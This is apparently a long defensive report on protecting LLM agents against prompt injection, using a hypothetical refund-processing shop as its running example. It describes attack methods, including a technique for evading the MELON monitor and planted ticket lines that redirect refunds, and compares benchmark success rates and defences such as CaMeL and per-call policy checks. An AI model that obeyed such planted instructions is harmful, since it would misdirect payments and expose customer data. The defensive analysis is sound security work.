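| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
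| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful requests | 100% |

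The last two are defences against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model, and the other ten are defences against prompt injection. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't use the same tests for all of them.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which doesn't help against this attack because the agent is still trying to fulfil that request.

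A more elaborate attack defeated MELON. MELON runs the model a second time with only the task of summarising what the tools returned, on the theory that a planted instruction will cause the same tool call again. An attacker who knows this can add a line telling the model to ignore the planted instruction if its task is a summary, so the tool call does not recur and MELON misses the attack.

People did even better than the programs. On a set of scenarios that both attempted, the human participants succeeded in 100%, the automated search in 69% and a fixed attack in none. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, so a lone attacker would probably do worse.

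These results are strong evidence against the original claims but weaker evidence about what would happen to the shop. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked classifiers, their program had access to the classifier's confidence score. The shop's attacker would see only whether his refund arrived. But he might be able to download the same classifier and practise on it, and the human participants succeeded with limited information and feedback.

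The researchers still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Most of the malicious injections that Google found on the web looked amateurish, so a classifier could save the shop a good deal of trouble, as long as the shop doesn't rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

### What newer models withstand

That study covered defences for models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since put much more effort into hardening their models. Many of the developers' newer figures use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in breaking AI systems. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one such competition, which focused on indirect prompt injection. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI institutes.

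In the table below, the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, the Fable 5 figure from the agency Digital Applied (2026), and the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. All three outlets took most or all of their figures from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from OpenAI. Safeguards are protections added around the model, such as classifiers. A dash means the source didn't give that detail.

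| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against an adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | – | 0.41% |
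| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | – | – | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | – | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Averaged per query | – | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |

Failure rates are falling quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 3.77% of the time on the GPT-Red test, so Astra cut the rate by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Anthropic's rate on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The two companies' Gray Swan figures may not be comparable, because the collection of attacks changes over time.

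The setting affects resistance to planted instructions at least as much as the model does. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the constrained coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, an attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts. The shop therefore can't assume that the best number in a system card applies to an agent that reads refund tickets.

A related or newer model may not be equally resistant. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol, another model in Astra's family, stopped 97.13% of indirect attacks. Its failure rate of 2.87% is about 14 times Astra's. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test, but on coding and computer-use safety tests it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models than those in the table, and the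 newer models need their own tests.

The main public evidence on Google's Gemini 4 is a claim by PromptArmor, a security company. The company says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on office tasks, is the only benchmark known to have achieved any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and benefits from having the hardest test. If the claim is true, it suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually resistant but not immune.

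### How to interpret a low percentage

An attack success rate can measure the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ greatly. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a number of browser environments and reported that 1.4% of all attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That is an average of 1.4 successes per environment, although they may all have occurred in a few weak environments. The chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets in could therefore be much higher than 1.4%.

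Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, by the 3/N rule from the discussion of accidents. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that browser agents are safe from wordings that nobody tried.

OpenAI's two figures for Astra also differ more than the number of attempts would explain. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but Gray Swan found 8.5% even with safeguards on. Gray Swan's attacks were a curated set, so they may have been stronger. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach for both training and testing, and a model tends to do better against the kind of attacker it trained with. Because Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks were fixed, an attacker who tailored the wording to Astra might succeed more often still.

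### An attacker who can try all night

Even Astra's 0.21% attack success rate would be a problem for the shop. If that rate applied to each hostile ticket, 1,000 such tickets a year would produce about two successful attacks, with an 88% chance of at least one. With the shop's broad payments key, the expected-loss formula gives about $420,000 a year. An attacker who filed ten tickets a night would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within 33 nights.

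The Opus 4.6 results don't fit the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. In the actual results, at least one succeeded in only 78.6% of cases, so some agents may be much safer than the formula suggests. Others will have a weakness that an attacker finds quickly, and the same attack may work against other companies whose agents run on the same model.

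The attacker can also rent the same model, build a rough copy of the refund agent and try thousands of wordings on it before filing a ticket, much as Khan tested his planted title on a copy of Cline's repository. Limiting how many tickets a customer can file would slow down an attacker who experiments on the live agent, but it would do little against one who has already found a wording that works.

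### Should developers assume the model will be fooled?

OWASP, Willison and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre all advise developers to build systems on the assumption that an injection will eventually succeed. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The argument is that a model can't offer the guarantee that a parameterised query does, because testing a model can only show that the attacks tried so far have failed.

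Developers can reply that this standard is too strict. Companies let employees read email even though some will fall for scams, and a model that resists 99.79% of attacks may well be harder to fool than a tired employee. Hardening also takes very little effort from customers, who only have to switch to a newer model, and it works where stricter controls would stop the agent from doing its job. OpenAI's training is designed to leave legitimate work unaffected. Classifiers have a more visible drawback, since Nasr and colleagues found that they raised more false alarms than the other defences.

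Planted instructions that fool one agent can also fool every other agent that uses the same model. One clerk's gullibility doesn't spread to every other clerk, so the comparison with employees only partly holds.

The two sides are closer in practice than the headlines suggest. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Penligent, a security vendor, summarises OpenAI's March 2026 guidance as advice to design systems that limit the effects of a successful manipulation. So OpenAI, the leading developer of hardened models, doesn't tell customers to rely on hardening alone. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much access an agent can safely have once its model resists nearly all planted instructions.

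Whether a model's resistance is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. An agent that summarises newsletters could reasonably rely on Astra's resistance. For the shop to rely on hardening alone, the target set earlier was one failure in 20,000 hostile tickets, and Astra's measured rate is about one in 480. Even if a later model met the target, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 attacks with no successes, and the result would hold only for attacks like those tested. The shop can reduce its losses much sooner with designs that don't depend on the model's resistance.

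## Which designs keep untrusted text from steering actions?

Developers who expect a model to be fooled eventually can still design the surrounding software to limit the harm. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so their six patterns give up some generality by restricting an agent to little beyond its specific job.

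### Six patterns

Four of the patterns are simple to describe:

- **Action selector.** The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service bot might choose between sending a link to the customer's last order and pointing to the password settings.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model instance reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Ordinary code or another model combines the answers, so a hostile file can misrepresent only itself.
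- **Context minimisation.** The software deletes text that has served its purpose. A car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database search and then drop the message before it writes the quote, so a planted demand for a huge discount has no effect on the price.
- **Code-then-execute.** The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, and ordinary software runs it. CaMeL, described below, works this way.

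In the fifth pattern, plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user wants to send today's schedule to his boss, the agent plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email, because the body comes from the calendar.

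How well plan-then-execute protects an agent depends on which details the plan leaves to be filled in later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to finding files and then moving them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. Similarly, the shop's nightly plan would be to read tickets, look up customers and pay refunds, so it would already include the refund call an attacker wants. Plan-then-execute would prevent instructions in a ticket from making the agent wipe the database, but those instructions could still redirect a refund.

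The sixth pattern is the dual LLM, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before the others appeared together. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them. For example, when the privileged model needs an email address from a document, the quarantined model finds the address and the software stores it under a name such as $VAR. The privileged model then writes a call that sends mail to $VAR, and the software fills in the real address when the call runs.

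Researchers at Google DeepMind found that, in this design, an attacker can still change who receives a document without changing the planned action. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan and sends the document to the attacker.

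### CaMeL, step by step

The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, built CaMeL to close that gap and published it in March 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains the system with an email example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and the shop's refund agent could work the same way. In the refund example, customers now have to log in before they file a ticket, so the shop knows which account each ticket came from.

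First, the privileged model receives the shop's instructions and a description of the tools, but no tickets. From these alone it writes a program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
for ticket in get_tickets(since="yesterday"):
    claim = ask_quarantined_model(
        "Find the order number and the reason", ticket.text,
        format=Claim)
    order = get_order(claim.order_number)
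    if claim.reason in ALLOWED_REASONS:
        refund(order.payment, order.amount)
```

Second, an interpreter runs the program. At the third line, it passes one ticket's text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, here an order number and one reason from a short list.

Third, the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. The order number came from a ticket, so it counts as untrusted, and so does the order record the program looked up with it.

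Fourth, the interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor system, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect a call and its arguments, then allow or deny it and give a reason. In Willison's example, the assistant may send mail to a trusted address without asking, but the user has to approve an unknown one. This check closes the gap in the dual-LLM pattern because an address taken from the meeting notes carries a label showing its source.

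The shop's refund policy must specify how much influence untrusted text can have, because every refund depends on a ticket and a ban on all such influence would block every refund. A ticket may determine which order is refunded, but the order must belong to the account that filed the ticket, be recent, and not already have a refund. The amount must come from the order record. These are ordinary business rules that software can check without a language model.

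The shop could even drop the privileged model. The task is the same every night, so a developer could write the program once, have a colleague review it, and use a model only to parse the tickets.

### What an attacker can still do

| What the attacker tries | What happens in the redesigned agent |
|---|---|
| Plants a line asking for a refund of somebody else's payment | The policy refuses, because the order belongs to another account |
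| Plants a line asking the agent to copy another customer's address into his own record | Nothing, because the program contains no such call |
| Writes text in ticket seven to influence ticket eight | Nothing, because the quarantined model reads each ticket in a fresh prompt |
| Plants a line that makes the quarantined model report "arrived broken" | The shop pays, if the order is the attacker's own |
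| Claims, falsely, that his own kettle arrived broken | The shop pays |

The last two attempts succeed, but the attacker can recover only what he paid for his own order, and the first of these two gains him nothing that a plain lie wouldn't. L, the loss each time in the earlier formula, falls from as much as $200,000 to the price of a kettle. He could buy goods to claim refunds on them, or open more accounts, but shops where human clerks handle refunds face the same fraud.

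The fixed list of reasons matters because if the program instead saved the customer's reason as a sentence for staff, an attacker could write that sentence, and another agent might read it later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly warn that in an email assistant, a quarantined model that drafts a reply can include a planted instruction addressed to the user's coworkers or their agents, even though the privileged model never reads the draft.

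### Protecting the action but not the judgement

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, explain why the false claim gets through. They compare an agent to a compiler, which must turn a programmer's code into machine instructions without changing its meaning. An agent must likewise turn a user's intent into actions, and they argue that this requires four properties:

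- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- **Data flow integrity:** values reach only the places they are allowed to go.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant text doesn't sway the agent's decisions.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does only what it declares.

They credit CaMeL with fully enforcing the first two but neither of the others. Tool integrity is outside the shop's threat model, which assumes nobody has tampered with the tools. Judgment integrity is within it, because the quarantined model still has to decide what a ticket claims.

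Qu and colleagues define judgment integrity with an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data the agent must read, and J is the agent's decision. δ is text that an attacker adds to the data without changing the correct answer. The equation requires the decision to stay the same with or without the added text. The paper's example is an agent that reviews scientific manuscripts. An author inserts a sentence saying that leading experts consider the manuscript the best in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score. The agent has called no forbidden tool and sent nothing to the wrong place, so CaMeL's checks don't block the attack.

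In the shop, δ might be a paragraph about how loyal the customer is and how badly the staff have treated her, which shouldn't affect the agent's judgment of whether her kettle was broken. A false statement that the kettle was broken does bear directly on the decision, and a careful clerk who had only the ticket would believe it too. An agent with perfect judgment integrity would therefore probably still pay a customer who lied. To catch the lie, the shop needs evidence the customer didn't write, such as the courier's delivery record.

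According to Qu and colleagues, judgement is harder to protect than the other properties because the untrusted text is the evidence being judged. A developer can keep a ticket away from the payments key, but the model has to read the ticket to work out what it claims. For that step the shop still relies on training and classifiers, although a mistake there now does much less harm.

### What the protection costs in completed tasks

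Two groups have run CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated offices and banks from the previous section. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) used all 629 security tests. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the banking tests, with 16 ordinary tasks run three times each.

| Test | System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AgentDojo (Ma and Schmid) | Undefended agent | 70% | 31% |
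| Full AgentDojo (Ma and Schmid) | CaMeL | 30% | 0 of 629 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL, policy checks off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL, policy checks on | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL, policy checks off | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5 (Garby and colleagues) | CaMeL, policy checks on | 38% | 0 of 357 |

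With its checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in both studies but cut the number of ordinary tasks completed by roughly half. The size of that loss is uncertain because there were only sixteen banking tasks, and the 95% intervals around 67% and 38% overlap. CaMeL also isn't part of Ma and Schmid's main same-model comparison, so the drop from 70% to 30% may have other causes too. CaMeL's results depend heavily on how thoroughly developers document the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needs extra documentation to complete a reasonable share of tasks.

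The agents in the "checks off" rows still have two defenses, the program written in advance and the split between two models, and these alone stopped nearly all attacks. To explain why, Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program written for the task, such as a payment when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions.

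In these results, the policy checks blocked only a handful of extra attacks and lost almost half of the tasks, but they matter more against an attacker who knows the design. Such an attacker would concentrate on the other 47 pairs, where the program already contains a call worth hijacking. The shop's agent also has such a call, because its job is to pay refunds. The shop should therefore keep the checks and work on a policy that allows legitimate refunds.

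Garby and colleagues tried something similar with their own agent, Randori. Its program can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable, but only before it reads any data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Both were the same case, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If Randori isn't allowed to accept untrusted values, it blocks this attack, but it also can't do the task when the file is genuine.

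They also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a variable as secret only on the branch that runs, so a variable the program leaves unchanged can still reveal a secret. When a policy blocks a program, untracked code outside the interpreter tries again, and repeated attempts can reveal a secret one bit at a time. Both leaks affect private data more than payments. A company can't easily find such flaws by testing. Randori runs on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out the first kind of leak, and its retries take place in a simulated world before it accesses any real data.

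### Splitting the work between agents with different access

A company can get part of this protection without tracking every value by giving the untrusted text to an agent that can't act and having a separate program carry out the actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this design in GitHub Agentic Workflows. The agent can read the repository but holds no secrets and can't write to anything. Its requests, such as a new comment or a proposed code change, go into a buffer. After the agent stops, ordinary software checks whether the workflow's owner allowed that kind of request, enforces a limit on the number of requests, and removes unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests.

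This arrangement would have thwarted Guan's attacks, which relied on agents that could read keys on their own machines. It protects less against requests that are permitted but wrong. A hijacked agent can still request an allowed comment that contains the attacker's words. GitHub's documentation for the feature, *Safe Outputs*, also describes configurations that merge pull requests automatically, so an owner can undo much of the benefit with one setting.

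Splitting an agent helps only as much as the message format limits what one part can send to another. The Codex labelling workflow and Alhindi's payments team were both split, but text still passed from the agent that read outsiders' messages to a program that could act on it. If the shop splits its agent in two, the half that reads tickets should hand over only an order number and a reason from the list. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a related approach for teams of agents, which runs CaMeL in each agent and restricts what the agents can send each other.

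### Successors and products in 2026

In Ma and Schmid's tests, their system, SecureClaw, lost much less usefulness than CaMeL. A trusted gateway withholds private data from the agent and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary instead, such as the vendor and amount of an invoice. When the agent proposes an action, a separate program approves that exact request, and changing the recipient afterwards cancels the approval. Using GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw completed 61% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70% for the same model undefended, and let through 4 of 629 attacks. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every permitted action is what the user wanted, so the false refund claim would probably succeed here too.

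Other successors address risks that develop over time. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. Such a policy could approve each of a hundred refunds without checking the total. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. *SPA* (2026) extends advance planning and data tracking to agents that keep information between requests, which matters if text from Monday's tickets can reappear on Tuesday.

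Some of these ideas have reached products, mostly as experiments. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES for the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and it checks those labels before each tool call. By default, it also replaces untrusted text with a reference so that the main model doesn't see the text, as in the dual-LLM pattern. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, but only for selected tools so far.

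The shop would have to change some of FIDES's behaviour. The system treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, so the developers must remember to label the customer lookup as untrusted. If hiding is turned off, the first ticket would make the rest of the night's run untrusted. FIDES can also turn a blocked call into a request for human approval, but nobody will answer it overnight.

Google's Chrome browser borrows less from CaMeL. Google acknowledges that the main model planning the browser's actions still reads web pages and is therefore vulnerable to planted instructions. It added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, partly inspired by CaMeL. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about a proposed action and can veto it. A web page therefore can't easily give the critic instructions directly, but the critic is still a model making a judgement, so it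 can't offer the guarantee that a fixed program can.

McKerchar complains that nobody has a production-grade version of CaMeL and that no mainstream coding agent has adopted such patterns. Microsoft's releases weaken the second complaint a little, but a company that wants this protection today must still build much of it itself.

### Money and engineering effort

The extra model calls may not cost much. The quarantined model has a simpler job than the planner, so a smaller, cheaper model may be enough, and Willison notes that it could run on the user's computer. Microsoft lists the second call as a cost but adds that the main model saves tokens when it doesn't have to read long untrusted documents. The shop's bill might well go down, because it would make forty short calls to a cheap model instead of running an expensive one over an ever longer prompt.

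Engineering work is the larger burden. Developers must fully document every tool's output, because the program is written before any data arrives and depends on what each tool will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this a modest, one-time job. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's labelling system, a developer also has to write a function for each tool that carries labels from inputs to outputs, and either write a policy for it or choose a ready-made one. The shop has only a few tools, so this might take days. Qu and colleagues think it becomes impractical for an agent that draws on a large marketplace of third-party plugins.

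Policies also have to be maintained. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days and nobody updates the policy, the agent will refuse valid refund requests. The CaMeL paper lists this maintenance among the system's limitations, along with approval fatigue.

### Tasks where the text has to decide

These designs suit jobs where the operator knows in advance what should happen and the untrusted text only fills in details, but they work badly when the text determines what to do next. An agent fixing a bug reads an error message, chooses a command because of it, reads the result and chooses another. No program written beforehand can contain all those choices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent lets it see other people's code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. That would stop most planted instructions,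 but the agent would also lose the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

A capable enough planner can also undo the separation. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policy checks off, its privileged model wrote a program that could make whichever tool call the file specified. The model wrote the program from the trusted request alone, as the design requires, but the file's contents still determined the action, and attacks succeeded.

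Better engineering can recover some of the lost tasks, as Randori and SecureClaw did, but probably not all. Garby and colleagues cite a similar system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 tasks in a simulated workplace chat with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

The shop's refunds fall between the two kinds of task. A ticket influences whether the shop pays, but the outcome comes from a list that the shop wrote. If a customer wants half an order sent to her mother, the rest in a different colour and the delivery charge refunded, the program doesn't cover her request, and the agent can leave her ticket for the staff to read in the morning.

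## How should credentials and access be arranged?

If the interpreter or the refund policy contains an error, a planted line may still produce a bad call in the redesigned refund program. The loss then depends on what the shop's keys allow. Those keys are as broad as before, so the next step is to limit what the agent can do with them.

### Credentials that expire

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time, preferring temporary credentials, and revoking elevated access when a task ends. The shop could follow this advice by replacing its two permanent keys with a small service that issues a token for each ticket. Each token would cover one customer's record and orders and expire after ten minutes.

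The token's expiry protects the shop if somebody steals the token and tries to use it the next day. It does little against a hijacked agent, which misuses the token while it is still valid, so only the token's narrow scope limits the loss in that case.

Software publishing shows what expiry can and can't do. Maintainers used to store a long-lived npm token in their CI pipeline, as Cline did. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) calls such tokens a primary vector for supply-chain attacks and sets out a plan to revoke the oldest kind. The replacement, trusted publishing, uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service prove an identity to another. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes how it works:

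1. The maintainer registers a particular workflow with npm, giving its repository, filename and environment.
2. When the workflow runs, the CI service vouches for its identity.
3. npm compares that identity with the registration and accepts the package on the strength of a short-lived credential.

This system stores no token, so there is no risk of deleting the wrong one. Cline switched to it after its incident. If it had switched earlier, whoever published the unauthorised release on 17 February would have had no leftover token to use.

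GitHub's announcement also said that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", but that claim was too strong. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May 2026. The attacker exploited a workflow that handled outsiders' pull requests unsafely, poisoned the shared cache, and took the short-lived credential from the memory of the machine running the release. The attacker then published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes. InfoQ (2026) reports that the malware collected cloud credentials from developers' machines and CI systems. The published accounts don't mention an AI agent, but an attacker could also poison a shared cache through an agent that can write to it.

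### Acting with the customer's rights

An agent with a shared service account can access every customer's data, even when serving only one. In *AI Agents Security*, the blogger Ayende argues that developers should instead treat an agent as an outsider with the same access as the user it represents. A customer of an online shop might still talk the agent into requesting a neighbour's orders, but the server would refuse, just as it would if the customer had changed the customer number in a web address.

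Now that customers must log in to file a ticket, the shop can have the agent process each ticket with the rights of the customer who filed it. This works unusually well because the customer who can plant text in the ticket is the one whose rights the agent has, so a hijacked agent could show that customer only their own records.

The approach suits other agents less well. Readers of Ayende's post pointed out that a shopping agent may read reviews by other people, and a planted review could make it spend the customer's money. They also worried about agents that act for insiders with broad rights, such as a bank representative. Ayende replied that the approach protects the system more than the user.

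Customers can't pay themselves refunds, so an agent with only a customer's rights can't either. It can request a refund, but another program has to approve and pay it.

### A broker that holds the key

A credential broker is software that keeps the real key and makes the call on the agent's behalf. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) specifies a broker that gives agents short-lived substitutes, so they never hold a long-lived credential. The document is an individual proposal that lapsed in September 2026, but companies already sell similar products.

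Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company moved to a broker. Code written by Claude used to run in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could steal them just by using prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic now keeps the credentials for outside tools in a vault. When Claude calls one of these tools, a proxy receives a token for that session, fetches the matching credential and contacts the outside service. Docker's *Credentials* describes a simpler version, in which the agent's requests carry a placeholder and a proxy on the user's machine replaces it with the real key.

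Anthropic considers narrow tokens an obvious precaution but doesn't want to depend on them. A developer who narrows a token is guessing what the model can't do with it, and that guess may be wrong for a cleverer model. This is a good reason to add a broker while still keeping the token narrow. A broker would have kept the keys out of reach in Guan's GitHub attacks, but by itself it doesn't stop a hijacked agent from requesting a refund.

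A broker is more useful when it also inspects the request. In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic routes git commands through a proxy that checks the branch name and destination repository before each push. The shop's broker could check refunds in the same way.

### Permission for a tool and permission for its arguments

Writing the agent's permissions into its prompt doesn't enforce them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models explicit lists of the tools they could use and found that the models didn't reliably keep to them. A proxy outside the model, which hid forbidden tools and checked again when the model made a call, cut unauthorised calls to zero. The proxy doesn't help if one agent hands work to another that has broader permissions.

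Even a perfect tool list doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool on the list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) separates two controls that developers often confuse. A capability gate decides which tools an agent can call, while per-call authorisation decides whether a particular call, with its values, should go ahead. The adversary in the paper's threat model, like the shop's, controls only the content that the agent reads.

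The audited frameworks, already described as checking tools but not values, differ in detail:

- **LangChain and LangGraph** look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can add human approval, but it isn't on by default.
- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Its descriptions of the arguments cover their form only.
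- **Stripe's toolkit** limits the agent to a list of actions and to whatever the Stripe key allows. Within those limits it forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and payment.

Mellafe Zuvic built a mock payment system and gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, his own policy check, which blocked it because the attacker's account wasn't on the merchant's list of allowed accounts.

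ScopeGate blocks any tool that isn't in its policy, any restricted argument that isn't on an approved list, any amount outside the permitted range, and any call that lacks a required key for preventing duplicates. It also blocks the call if the check crashes. In the tests, it blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts. An attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal made 40 more attempts. Of these, 29 produced an unauthorised call, and ScopeGate blocked all 29.

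The prepared attacks exposed a bug in an earlier version. Testing whether the special value NaN ("not a number") is greater than any amount always returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than the ceiling lets NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic fixed this by requiring the amount to be a real number within the range. The bug suggests that a policy check needs the same hostile testing as other security software, preferably by someone other than its author. So far, he has tested his own tool.

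ScopeGate also approved all ten legitimate calls, but ten is a small sample. A check that refused a quarter of legitimate refunds would still approve all ten about 6% of the time.

This control is more urgent for some models than for others. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted unauthorised calls in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagships. A shop with forty tickets a night might well choose a cheaper model, but even flagships fail too often to run without this control.

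### One refund at the policy check

A fixed list of approved accounts suits payouts to a merchant but not refunds, whose correct recipient changes with every ticket. *ToolFence* (2026) instead fixes the exact value that each sensitive argument must have and allows one use of it. The shop can do something similar by deriving the permitted values from its own records.

Suppose the shop caps automatic refunds at $200 each and $3,000 a night. Its check needs four inputs.

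| Input | Where the check gets the true value | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The signed token for this run | Must be the refund agent, working on this ticket |
| Ticket | The ticket database | Must be open, recent and not already paid |
| Recipient | The order record | Must be the card that paid for an order on the account that filed the ticket |
| Amount | The order record and a running total | No more than the customer paid, and within both caps |

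Suppose a line planted in ticket seven leads the model to request a $190 refund to a card belonging to the attacker's friend. The caller is the refund agent, the ticket is open, and the amount is within both caps. But the card was never used to pay for anything on the account that filed the ticket, so the check rejects the request before it reaches the payments company. The audited frameworks would have allowed it by default.

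The shop could buy much of this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released a policy service in March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each request and checks it outside the agent's own code. The service refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is a refund tool that only a user named John may use. The example's description allows refunds of $500 or less, but its code allows only refunds under $500.

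A more serious difficulty is that the model may supply the facts a policy checks. According to AWS, a policy can use only the arguments of the call and details from the caller's token. If the model supplies both the recipient and the name of the ticket's owner, a rule comparing them only checks that the model is consistent. The shop would have to put the customer's account in the signed token and have the refund tool look up the order itself.

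AWS also evaluates each request separately, so the nightly refund total needs its own counter. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) advises keeping such counts outside the prompt, because a retry can cut off or replay the transcript. If the count were kept in the prompt, a crash after the tenth refund could reset it to zero.

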